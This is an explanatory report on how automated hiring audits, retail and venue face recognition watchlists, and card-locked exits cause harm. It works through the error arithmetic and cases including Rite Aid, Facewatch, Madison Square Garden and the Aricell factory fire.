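The law relies on complaints. The city asks anyone who complains to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. By September 2024 the city had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), though some employers had stopped using the tools. That does not necessarily make hiring fairer, because nobody has to audit human recruiters.

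In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement, covering July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits.

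According to an IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. The department had received two complaints in two years. Reading websites more carefully would evidently have caught more violations, though it would not have revealed tools that employers kept secret.

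The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has more capacity to carry them out. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Firms like WilmerHale and DCI, which conducts these audits, have a commercial interest in warning employers about enforcement, but the larger budget and staff make the warning plausible.

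### Other laws for hiring software

While the city promises stricter enforcement, the federal government is withdrawing standards that the city's audits rely on. The city takes its racial and ethnic categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers report the makeup of their workforce. EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish the form, which could force the city to write its own list of categories.

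The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reports that the agency had projected a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios, but employers would have a weaker federal benchmark to compare them with.

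The European Union's AI Act is broader and gives duties to developers as well as employers. It classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias and design the software so that a person can oversee it, with automation bias in mind. Employers will have to tell applicants about the software and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

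Colorado has had similar trouble implementing a broad law. Its 2024 act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to assess their systems' impact. In August 2025 legislators delayed the start from February to June 30, 2026, giving them another session to amend it.

Illinois has a narrower law, which has applied since January 1, 2026. Employers must tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and must not use it in ways that discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law also forbids using zip codes as a stand-in for protected traits. Unlike New York City's law, it prohibits discriminatory results, but it doesn't require employers to run or publish an audit. An applicant in Illinois may therefore have a stronger claim than one in New York but less information to support it.

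Under California regulations in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer tested its software for bias can count in its favor if someone sues, and a lack of testing can count against it. The quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results also matter. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasing pressure from state regulators.

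This gives employers a better incentive than New York's law, under which an honest audit with a bad result may mainly expose the employer to a lawsuit. But California employers can keep their results private until there is a dispute. A company using its tests as a defense would presumably have to reveal them, including the kind of data that Workday has so far kept confidential.

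## Face recognition at shops, homes and arenas

When face recognition software at a door matches a visitor with a photo on a list, staff may publicly tell the visitor to leave. Some shops have ejected the wrong person after an alert, and others have ejected people whom the software recognized correctly but whom staff had wrongly accused of theft. In New York, an arena company used accurate matches to keep out lawyers who had done nothing wrong.

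### From a photograph to an alert

Patrick Grother's *Face Recognition* (2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks the process into steps.

1. The software finds the face in the camera image and aligns it.
2. A neural network turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. Résumé-ranking software does the same with text.
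3. The software compares this template with one made from a stored photo and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the two photos as showing the same person.

The network learns from examples to give two photos of one person similar templates, but whoever owns the system chooses the threshold.

A phone that unlocks by face recognition makes a one-to-one comparison between the person holding it and a single stored face. Apple says a random stranger has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing this check. When the owner tries to unlock the phone, the only possible error is a failure to match. A shop that looks for known thieves makes a one-to-many search, comparing every visitor with every face on its watchlist. Each comparison is another chance for an innocent visitor to be falsely matched.

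If the false match rate for one comparison is m and the list contains N people, the chance that an unlisted visitor matches at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − m)^N ≈ N × m (when N × m is small)

With a false match rate of one in a million and 1,000 listed faces, about one visitor in 1,000 triggers a false alert. The same accuracy protects a phone very well, but a false match is a thousand times more likely in the shop. Grother notes that some algorithms instead keep the chance of a false alert roughly constant as the list grows. For the rest, the usual remedy is to raise the threshold when the list gets longer.

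### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people visit a large store in a day, and software compares each visitor's face with a list of 1,000 faces. That makes 10 million comparisons, so at one false match per million, the software will produce 10 false alerts. If five listed people also come in and the software catches 90% of them, it will produce 4.5 correct alerts on average, so only 31% of the 14.5 alerts will be correct.

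The store could raise its threshold. This would cut false matches to one in 10 million, but the system would catch only 80% of listed visitors (second column below).

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per day | 10 | 1 |
| Listed visitors caught | 4.5 | 4 |
| Listed visitors missed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 80% |

The higher threshold wrongly flags nine fewer customers a day but misses one more listed person every two days. The lower threshold is justified only if missing a listed person is at least 18 times as bad as wrongly flagging a customer. That might be true of someone who has attacked staff with a knife, but hardly of someone who once stole a packet of razor blades.

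The shop can also shorten its list. Halving the number of faces halves the false alerts, and if the shop removes people who live far away, it will lose few correct alerts.

### Whose faces the software confuses

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page summarizing the agency's tests, false matches happen mainly because two people look alike, and they occur even with excellent photos. The risk therefore varies from person to person, and someone who resembles a listed thief may set off an alert on every visit. Identical twins are an extreme case. According to Grother's slides, 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin.

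The rate also differs by race, sex and age. To measure this, NIST compares good portraits of different people who share a sex, an age group and a place of birth. Grother gives results for one algorithm, which the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. The test used a threshold meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall.

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | About 1 in 16,000 |
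| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | About 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | About 1 in 72 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 200. An older Nigerian woman will not necessarily set off 200 times as many alerts in a British supermarket, because few of the faces on the store's list will belong to other Nigerian women of her age. The makeup of the list matters as much as the algorithm. Grother illustrates this with invented figures for two groups, assuming that the system never confuses a member of one group with a member of the other.

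| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People on the list | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| False match rate within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| False matches in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

Group A makes up a fifth of the list but accounts for 96% of the false matches. Adding more people from group A further raises the risk of a false match for innocent members of that group. A shop does this when it watches one ethnic group more closely and so lists more of its members.

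These differences may arise partly because developers train their networks on too few faces from some groups. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports this explanation.

NIST reported in 2019 that most of the algorithms it tested (189, according to Biometric Update) performed differently for different demographic groups. Defenders of the technology replied that the average algorithm was the wrong one to look at. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, pointed out that the most accurate algorithms in the same data had tiny differences between groups. This is a fair point about what a careful buyer can achieve, and a large ratio between two very small error rates may harm almost nobody. But NIST's ongoing tests find that false match rates still vary by demographic group for most algorithms that companies submit,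 so a shop has to ask which algorithm it is buying.

Missed matches can also result from poor lighting, which can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and from cameras at the wrong angle for very tall or very short people, according to NIST. Age also affects accuracy, and algorithms recognize people between 30 and 60 best. Clearview AI's algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when it searched for them ten years after they were photographed in their early teens.

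The best current software is nonetheless very good. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from a photo taken in 2021 and from another with his head turned 90 degrees. But very small or blurred images can cause the software to mistake one person for another, and shops often have few better ones.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers. In a lawsuit filed in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), which enforces US consumer protection law, described how the system worked in practice.

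Store security staff built the list from security camera stills, phone pictures and occasionally news reports. Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept the images indefinitely. When the software found a match above the threshold, it sent an alert with both photos to employees' phones. It also calculated a confidence score but generally left it out of the alert, so employees could not tell a strong match from one just above the threshold.

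Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to call out the name on the entry first, but more than half of the entries had no name.

Some of the mistakes were obvious. One entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Another entry came from a store in the Bronx, but over 99% of its more than 1,000 alerts came from the Los Angeles area. A shoplifter from the Bronx is very unlikely to be in a particular Los Angeles drugstore, so nearly all the alerts there would have been false even with good software. Rite Aid could have avoided many of these false alerts by sending each store a local list.

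A single average error rate would also have hidden this problem, because one blurred photo can match hundreds of people while a good photo matches none. Rite Aid had written standards for lighting and head position but often ignored them. It had a button for reporting a "bad match", and employees recorded thousands of false positives even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

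Employees followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so upset. In another store, the software matched a Black woman with a photo of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before noticing the mistake.

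Rite Aid had installed the system mostly in cities. About 80% of all its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas were more likely to have low confidence scores. That suggests more false matches there, though worse cameras or lighting in those stores could have contributed. Rite Aid never checked. One internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

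Rite Aid settled, so no court tested these allegations. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with them, and that the program was a pilot in a limited number of stores, which it had ended more than three years earlier. The FTC spoke of hundreds of stores. Both descriptions may be accurate, since the FTC's complaint implies that fewer than 300 stores had the system at the time of the 900 alerts. But eight years is a long time for a pilot, and Rite Aid did not measure the false positive rate, which a pilot should establish.

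The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The FTC announced that the company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to tell people when it put them on a list or acted against them because of a match, and it would have to answer complaints in writing.

### How Facewatch's list works

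The supplier Facewatch had cameras in more than 100 British shops by July 2026, including branches of Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026).

Facewatch's list holds people whom it considers reasonably suspected of crime or disorder. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog post that draws on a 2022 complaint to the data protection regulator, police forces can add entries, but most come from shop staff, who upload a photo and a short account of what they say happened. At the time of the complaint, staff could report incidents from the previous two years, in categories that included theft, verbal abuse, "urban explorer" and "other". Nobody needs to have reported the incident to the police, and Facewatch does not tell people that they have been added.

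The company then sends each shop a local list. According to the complaint, an entry reached subscribing shops within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in very rural areas. This avoids Rite Aid's worst problem, which was looking for New York suspects in California. But because shops share entries, one employee's mistake can exclude a person from businesses that have never dealt with them.

Facewatch says its system is 99.98% accurate, a figure SmarterArticles describes as the company's own judgment of its matches, not the result of an independent test. The system uses two algorithms in sequence and then a human reviewer, which should remove many false matches. The meaning of the percentage depends on what the company counts. If 0.02% of *visitors* were wrongly flagged, a store with 10,000 visitors a day would have two false alerts daily, but if 0.02% of *alerts* were wrong, the same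 store might go years without one. Neither rate would count as an error a customer whom the shop had accused by mistake and the software then recognized correctly.

### Shoppers whom staff wrongly ejected

That is what happened to Byron Long, aged 66, at a B&M store in Cardiff in April 2025. Staff told him he was barred for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit. He had actually bought one packet of cat treats for £7, and the store's video confirmed that he had paid. B&M apologized and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused.

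Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional, had a similar experience at a Home Bargains in Chester in February 2026. Someone had wrongly linked him to a shoplifting incident. He called the number on Facewatch's poster and heard a recording that told him to send an email.

Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's in south London when staff looked from a phone to his face, took his shopping and made him leave. The software had sent an alert about another man, and staff approached the wrong customer. When Rajah asked why, they pointed him to a poster and told him to contact Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. To find out whether he was on the list, he had to send the company a photo and a copy of his passport (Eastern Eye, *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error*). Facewatch replied that it had no incidents or alerts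 associated with him. Sainsbury's gave him a £75 voucher, and he told reporters he had felt like a criminal, according to The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender*.

In August, staff at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich wrongly removed Matt Arnold from the store. This time the company suspended the store's facial recognition cameras and offered Arnold a £150 voucher, which he gave to a food bank, as Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reports.

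It is hard to know how common such cases are. Shops do not publish the number of people they approach by mistake, and someone who is embarrassed may stop going rather than complain. Big Brother Watch's *BBC- Man wrongly kicked out of Sainsbury’s shop using facial recognition* (2026) quotes a staff member saying that the group regularly hears from people wrongly caught. The group campaigns against the technology, so people with complaints are likely to contact it, but their complaints may still be true.

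### Whether "human error" is a defense

In several of these cases, the companies said that the technology was not at fault. After Rajah's removal, Sainsbury's said that the wrong person had been approached and that Facewatch's software had never wrongly identified anyone in its stores, according to BBC's *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*.

This may well be true of the software, but the staff are also part of the system Sainsbury's chose to install, because an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Without the alert, nobody would have approached Rajah. Under the "but-for" test that Lindner and Bentzen used in their program, both the alert and the employee's mistake were causes of his removal.

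As the software improves, human error makes up a larger share of the mistakes. Suppose Facewatch sends 1,000 alerts and 99.98% of them are correct, leaving an average of 0.2 false alerts. If staff approach the wrong customer after 1% of the alerts, they will confront about ten innocent people. The company could still truthfully quote its 99.98% accuracy, but that figure would leave out the staff's mistakes, which customers would reasonably care about.

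Mistakes of this kind are also predictable. Grother rates current algorithms as far better than people at comparing photos of strangers, particularly when the people are tired, untrained, hurried or looking at an unfamiliar ethnic group. This describes many supermarket employees checking a match on a phone. They may also trust the algorithm over their own judgment (automation bias). People can still be better at ruling out a match, for instance by noticing a scar or mole in only one picture, but they need time and a reason to look.

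Human error is a better defense for Facewatch than for the shop. If an alert clearly showed the right man and a guard walked up to somebody else, Facewatch could do little beyond improving its instructions. But the shop hires and trains the guard and decides what staff do after an alert. It could require a second employee to compare the photos, or tell staff to talk to the customer privately before taking their shopping. If the shop had done all this and the guard ignored it, the shop would have a reasonable excuse. The FTC similarly treated Rite Aid's lack of training and supervision as the company's own failure.

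The defense is weakest in Long's case. The software recognized him as its designers intended, but the list was wrong. Before face recognition, an employee who misremembered Long could have confronted him only in one store, while on duty. The software made the mistake permanent and could repeat it elsewhere.

Customers also have trouble finding out who is responsible. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, an October 2026 article about shoppers trying to clear their names, describes a "dizzying lack of clarity" about this. Facewatch says that it is legally in charge of the data for the whole network, and advertises this as a way to spare shops the regulatory work. But a customer who has just had to give up their shopping will naturally ask the shop.

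### The regulator and the police

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told Facewatch in February 2022 that it had broken the law in eight ways, SmarterArticles reports. The regulator said that, among other things, the company had kept data too long and fallen short in its handling of sensitive data and its treatment of children. It had also not properly balanced shops' interest in preventing crime against people's rights. Facewatch made changes, such as keeping repeat offenders' photos for one year after the last offense instead of two. In March 2023 the regulator accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate purpose and closed the case without taking enforcement action.

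That decision allowed the system to continue but did not confirm that any particular entry was fair. A regulator can check how long a company keeps photos, but it cannot easily check the facts behind an entry, such as whether a man in Cardiff paid for his cat treats.

In July 2026 Facewatch announced that it would also alert the police, on average within four seconds, when the "worst offenders" on its list entered a shop. Civil liberties groups called this a "dangerous escalation", according to Stan. By late October the company was testing Facewatch Live, which assembles incident reports, video and witness statements into files for the police. The company would not say which forces were taking part.

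An alert about a violent offender could protect shop workers, who otherwise have to deal with him alone until help comes. Restricting the alerts to a short list would reduce false ones but not eliminate them. Suppose 100 shops each have 2,000 visitors a day and check them against a list of 50 people. That is 10 million comparisons, and at one false match per million the police would receive ten false alerts a day. Running two algorithms in sequence might greatly reduce that number, but four seconds leaves little time for a person to compare the photos before the message goes out.

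A false alert to the police is also worse than one to a guard. Officers who expect a violent man may use force on the person they find, so the threshold for calling them should be higher than for watching someone in an aisle. The case files are less risky in this respect, since an officer can review the evidence before approaching anyone.

### Whether the cameras reduce theft

Sainsbury's introduced the cameras because of rising theft and violence against its staff. According to SmarterArticles, the supermarket claims a 46% fall in logged incidents and plans to expand their use from 55 stores to more than 200 by Christmas 2026. If the cameras caused that fall, they would be a major benefit, especially to employees who face threats.

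The figure alone does not show that the cameras caused the fall. Shops tend to install security after an unusually bad period, and incidents would often fall afterwards anyway. A store that averages 100 incidents a month and buys cameras after a month with 140 can expect a 29% fall even if the cameras do nothing. Staff may also log fewer incidents, or thieves may go to a nearby shop without cameras.

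Sainsbury's could use the expansion to test the cameras properly. It could choose at random which of the next 150 or so stores get cameras first, then compare incidents there with incidents in the stores still waiting. It could also count thefts at neighboring shops and publish how many customers staff approached by mistake. Extra guards or entrance signs might account for some of the benefit, so a few stores could try those without the cameras.

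### Lawyers at Madison Square Garden

In November 2022 Kelly Conlon, a New Jersey lawyer, took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall in New York. Face recognition software correctly identified her, and security guards stopped her in the lobby and made her leave. The hall's owner, Madison Square Garden Entertainment, had barred every lawyer at firms with cases against it. Conlon's firm was suing a restaurant business connected with the company, though she was not working on the case.

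More accurate software might have found her sooner, but it would otherwise have made no difference to her. NIST's tables also would not help anyone decide whether the rule was fair.

The company argued that lawsuits create an adversarial atmosphere, and said it had informed the firms of its policy in advance. It has some reason to worry that a lawyer preparing a case might question its employees or gather evidence during a concert. But this concern applies to very few of the lawyers it barred, because the policy covered whole firms, including people who had never seen the case files. A narrower rule could have barred only lawyers working on a case, or let them in on condition that they did not talk to staff about it.

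The wider rule looks more like pressure on the firms. New York's attorney general warned in January 2023 that the bans might discourage lawyers from taking legitimate cases, including discrimination claims. If they did, the people harmed would include injured customers and mistreated employees who could not find a lawyer, and no count of visitors turned away would include them.

Private businesses can generally choose their customers, as long as they do not discriminate by race, sex or another protected trait. Working for a firm that is suing the business is not a protected trait. But New York has long had a law that stops theaters and concert halls from turning away people with valid tickets. The law does not cover sports events. In November 2022, a judge relied on it to order the company to admit some of the barred lawyers if they had tickets to concerts or shows, though the company could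 still refuse to sell them tickets. An appeals court lifted the order in 2023.

A venue could have written the same rule in 1990, but a guard could not have memorized the faces of a thousand lawyers. Enforcing a list took so much effort that businesses listed only people they badly wanted to keep out. Law firms post their lawyers' portraits online, so a company can now add a whole firm to its face recognition list in an afternoon. It could do the same with journalists or critics, whose pictures are just as easy to find.

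### Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers

In an apartment building, face recognition uses a list of people to let in rather than people to keep out. In 2018 the owner of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex of more than 700 apartments in Brooklyn, asked New York State for permission to replace its key fobs with face recognition. The owner said this would make the buildings safer. Most of the tenants were Black, and many were women or elderly. More than 130 of them filed a formal objection in 2019, and the owner dropped the plan that November.

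The tenants worried partly about errors. Grother once remarked that a missed match in a one-to-one check might be merely an inconvenience, since the user can usually try again. That is true of unlocking a phone. If a building's entry system fails to recognize a tenant 1% of the time and she comes home twice a day, it will reject her about once every 50 days, or once every ten days if the rate is 5%. A second attempt will often work, but not if the cause is a dark entrance or a camera too high for someone in a wheelchair.

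False matches also matter at such a door, because they let strangers in. NIST found higher false match rates for women, older people and people from Africa. In a building where many tenants are older Black women, a stranger of similar age and background would have a better chance of getting in. The system could therefore have been less secure for these tenants than its average accuracy suggested. Lowering the match threshold to reject fewer tenants would have let in more strangers.

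But the tenants' main objection would have applied even to a perfect system. They did not want their landlord to have a record of when they and their visitors came and went, which he might use to look for reasons to evict them. Their buildings already had cameras, and they saw little need for more. Key fobs also record who comes in, but a tenant can lend a fob to a relative or replace it if somebody copies it, which is impossible with a face.

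They also had less choice than a shopper does. Someone who dislikes the cameras at one supermarket can usually go to another, but a tenant with a regulated rent may not be able to afford another home. Landlords therefore have a strong reason to offer an ordinary key as well, at no extra charge. Offering a key would reduce the harm from both errors and surveillance, although a landlord who has to keep the old locks working would gain less from the new ones.

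The tenants succeeded partly because rent rules required the owner to get the state's approval, which let them object before anyone had scanned their faces. British shoppers, by contrast, usually learn about a list when they are being told to leave. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring landlords to get tenants' consent before collecting data for electronic entry systems.

### Who may write a list, and how to get off it

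A shop could be required to list only people convicted in court. This would have protected Long and Clayton, but it would make the list nearly useless, because most shoplifting never reaches a court. Shopkeepers have always been able to bar someone they believe has stolen from them, and a manager who saw the theft has good grounds for doing so.

Sharing an accusation with other shops calls for stronger evidence than barring someone from one. A manager's mistake about a customer would otherwise keep him out of a single shop, but if the entry goes to every subscriber within eight miles, it may cover most of the places where he buys food. A sensible rule would let a shop bar someone on its manager's word, but require a second person to watch the video before other shops receive the entry. In Long's case that would probably have taken a few minutes, since the video showed him paying.

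People also need to know that they are on a list. Shops may not have a suspect's address, but the first time they act on an alert, they can hand the person a printed notice with the date and place of the alleged incident and the name of someone who can correct the record. This would have helped Clayton, who had to formally request his data to learn what he was accused of. It seems unlikely to help a real thief, who already knows that the shop has recognized him.

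The Rite Aid settlement requires much of this, including notice and a written answer to complaints, but it does not require someone outside the company to decide them. For a supermarket, an internal review within a day or two might be enough. Excluding someone from their home or their only nearby pharmacy is more serious, so the company should have to let them in while an independent person reviews the evidence, unless there is a real danger of violence.

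An appeal of this kind would not have helped Conlon, because the company had made no factual mistake for her to correct. She could get off its list only if the lawsuit ended or she changed jobs. People in her position need lawmakers or courts to limit the reasons a venue may list someone.

Rajah was never on the list, and deleting an entry cannot help a person whom staff have confused with someone else, or an innocent twin whom the software keeps matching. Facewatch could probably stop the alerts by storing the innocent person's face with a note that he is not the suspect. He would then have to let the company keep a template of his face for as long as the suspect stays on the list.

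## Exit doors that stay locked in a fire

The Brooklyn tenants worried that a door might not open when they came home, but a door that needs a card or a fingerprint can also keep people from getting out. Such doors may have contributed to the deaths of 23 workers in a fire at Aricell's lithium battery factory in Hwaseong, South Korea, on June 24, 2024.

### The card lock at Aricell

The fire started at about 10:30 a.m. on the second floor of Building 3, where workers inspected and packed finished batteries. One battery exploded and set off others. According to 아리셀 대책위 (2024), a committee that campaigns with the victims' families, about 35,000 batteries were on that floor, many of them near the main exit. Anyone trying to reach that exit had to pass the fire. Within 42 seconds, smoke had made it impossible to see.

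Police found that workers caught in a South Korean factory fire had 37 seconds to escape but had to go through three doors to reach the emergency exit, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment and Police Hold Joint Briefing on Investigation Results* (2024). Some of the doors opened the wrong way for people leaving. Nobody had trained the workers to evacuate, and all 23 died about 20 meters short of the exit. In ABC News' *South Korean rescuers search burned factory after a blaze killed 22*, a fire officer said that video showed them trying extinguishers and then rushing to an area with no way out.

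One door on the route to the emergency exit opened only with an ID card or a registered fingerprint. The families' committee says that Aricell gave cards only to regular employees. Most of the dead were migrants whom an unlicensed agency had supplied. Kim (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that a committee advising the province compared the deaths among the 43 people on the floor.

| | On the floor | Died | Share |
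|---|---|---|---|
| Regular employees | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Non-regular workers, Korean | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Non-regular workers, migrant | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The provincial committee concluded that flames had blocked most of the exits and that the regular employees escaped through the door with the card lock. Most of the migrant workers did not know that this door existed, so some of them might have died even if it had been open.

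Aricell's lawyers gave two other reasons for doubting that the exits caused the deaths, according to the families' lawyers in 아리셀 대책위's *1심 판결로 본 아리셀 중대재해 참사* (2025). First, they said the company had set the door to unlock in a disaster. If so, the default was sensible, but the lock would have had to release within 37 seconds, and only people who knew about the door could have benefited. Second, they pointed out that two managers who knew where the exits were also died. Knowing the way out was therefore not always enough, though 17 of the 20 regular employees survived.

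Some people probably died because of the lock, but it is impossible to say how many. The Asia Business Daily's account of the police findings lists the route and the lack of training as causes and does not mention the lock. Still, when Aricell decided who should have a card, presumably for everyday security, it also decided who could use that door in an emergency.

### How the prosecutions ended

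In September 2025 a district court sentenced Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son Park Joong-un, a senior executive, to 15 years in prison each. In April 2026 an appeals court cut the sentences to four years for the father and seven for the son. Jung (2026) reported in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* that on October 20, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld those sentences and the company's fine of 800 million won (about $600,000).

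The appeals court reduced the sentences partly because the company had settled with bereaved families, and partly because the court read the rules on exits differently. Under Korean workplace regulations, a building where people make or handle certain dangerous substances needs an emergency exit as well as its normal entrance. The exit door must open in the direction of escape, and people must always be able to open it from inside.

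The trial court convicted the son of failing to keep the exits usable. According to the families' lawyers, it based the conviction on the batteries piled along the route and on a temporary wall. The appeals court acquitted him. It held that the rule required an exit for each building, not each floor, and that an exit on the first floor, where workers handled lithium, was enough. It also found that the law did not clearly define an emergency passageway that the company could have been required to keep clear.

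The courts also had to decide whether the second floor counted as a place where people handled dangerous substances. The trial court thought it did not, because the workers there handled finished batteries rather than lithium itself. The families' lawyers objected that the official list also covers materials containing lithium, which seems to include lithium batteries. Criminal courts have good reason to read such lists narrowly, since people should be able to know in advance what is a crime. But under this narrow reading, the requirement for a door that always opens from inside did not apply to the floor where the 23 people died.

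The remaining convictions did not depend on the lock. According to *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정* (최, 2026), the father was guilty of having no proper procedure for finding hazards, no adequate safety budget and no manual for an explosion or fire. Prosecutors said that a battery had exploded two days before the fire, and that the company had moved others made at the same time to the second floor without testing them. The son's conviction for negligence stood because he had failed to take other precautions.

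### Fail-safe and fail-secure locks

Designers of electric locks have to choose what happens when the power fails, and they make that choice long before any emergency, as with the derails in California and the brakes in the Pilbara. A fail-safe lock needs electricity to stay locked, so it opens in a power cut. The usual example is a magnetic lock, in which an electromagnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door. A fail-secure lock needs electricity to unlock, so it stays locked.

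A fail-safe lock, which opens when its power is cut, may stay locked in a fire because the fire may take several minutes to damage the wiring. Something else, usually the fire alarm, has to cut the power before then. At Aricell, even a half-minute delay would have used up most of the time available to escape.

If a door can only be locked or unlocked for everybody, each setting is wrong in some emergency.

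| | Locked in both directions | Unlocked in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | People may be trapped, and firefighters have to force the door | People can leave, and firefighters can enter |
| Intruder | The intruder stays out, but if he is already inside, people cannot get away from him | The intruder can walk in, but people can get away |
| False alarm | People cannot leave until someone releases the door | People can leave, but a thief could set off the alarm in order to get in |

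A designer would need to calculate expected harm to choose between the columns only because the table does not separate entering from leaving. If fires were common and intruders rare, for example, the calculation would favor unlocking the door whenever there was doubt.

### Locking the outside and leaving the inside free

In 1911 a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 garment workers, some of them behind a locked door. Prosecutors said the owners kept it locked to prevent theft. Modern building codes generally allow a door to be locked from the outside as long as people inside can still get out. The International Building Code, a model that most American states have adopted in some form, normally requires that people leaving by an escape route can open its doors without a key, special knowledge or special effort.

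The simplest way to let people out while keeping intruders out is to put a card reader on the outside and an ordinary handle on the inside. The handle pulls back the latch mechanically, so it works with or without power. Such a door can be fail-secure without trapping anybody, and an intruder still needs a card even after setting off a false alarm. The main remaining drawback is that firefighters need a key or tools to get in, so many buildings keep a key for them in a strongbox outside.

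A magnetic lock has no latch for a handle to pull back, so it is harder to make safe. The American code therefore allows a common type only if there are several independent ways to release it. A sensor unlocks the door when someone approaches from inside. If the sensor fails, a button beside the door cuts the current to the lock without going through the computer that checks cards. The lock must also release when the fire alarm goes off or the power fails.

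The locked door at Aricell would have failed the basic test because workers needed a card to get out through it. The company could have kept the card reader for people coming in and fitted a plain handle for people going out, but workers would still have needed to know where the door was.

### Doors that open after 15 seconds

A shop may want to slow down thieves leaving by the back door, and a hospital may want to slow down someone carrying off a newborn baby. The code allows such places to use a delayed-exit door. Pushing on it for up to three seconds sets off an alarm and starts a countdown that nobody can stop. The door opens after 15 seconds, or after 30 if the local authority has approved the longer delay. A sign explains the delay. The door opens without delay if the sprinklers or fire detectors activate, or if the power fails.

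The figures from Aricell show how much depends on that last condition. A person walking at 1.2 meters per second covers 20 meters in about 17 seconds. A 15-second door delay brings the total to 32 seconds, just within the 37 that the police said were available. A 30-second delay, or two doors in a row with 15-second delays, would bring it to 47 seconds, which is too long. The code generally prohibits more than one delayed door on an escape route, and it bars delayed doors from buildings with highly hazardous contents.

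A delayed-exit door exposes everyone inside to a small risk to reduce theft or abductions. That seems reasonable in a maternity ward with good fire detectors, where an abduction would be terrible and the delay would almost never matter. It is harder to justify in a shop, where the door is only there to reduce shoplifting, particularly if the detectors are badly maintained.

Prisons also cannot use doors that open freely from the inside, and neither can wards for people with dementia who might wander into traffic. The people inside depend on staff to let them out in a fire, so these buildings need enough staff at night as well as good locks.

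### A fire alarm during a shooting

On February 14, 2018, a former student shot 34 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, killing 17. The gunfire shook dust from the ceiling, and the dust set off the fire alarm. Students should leave their classrooms in a fire, but in a shooting they are usually safer behind a locked door.

A state commission later reconstructed what happened on each floor. The gunman killed 11 people on the first floor. On the second, people had heard the shots and stayed in their classrooms. He fired into some of the rooms but hit nobody. Many people on the third floor had not recognized the sounds as gunfire, so they responded to the alarm and filled the hallway, where he killed six. Chance may account for some of the difference between the two upper floors, but the alarm clearly brought people into the hallway, where he could shoot them.

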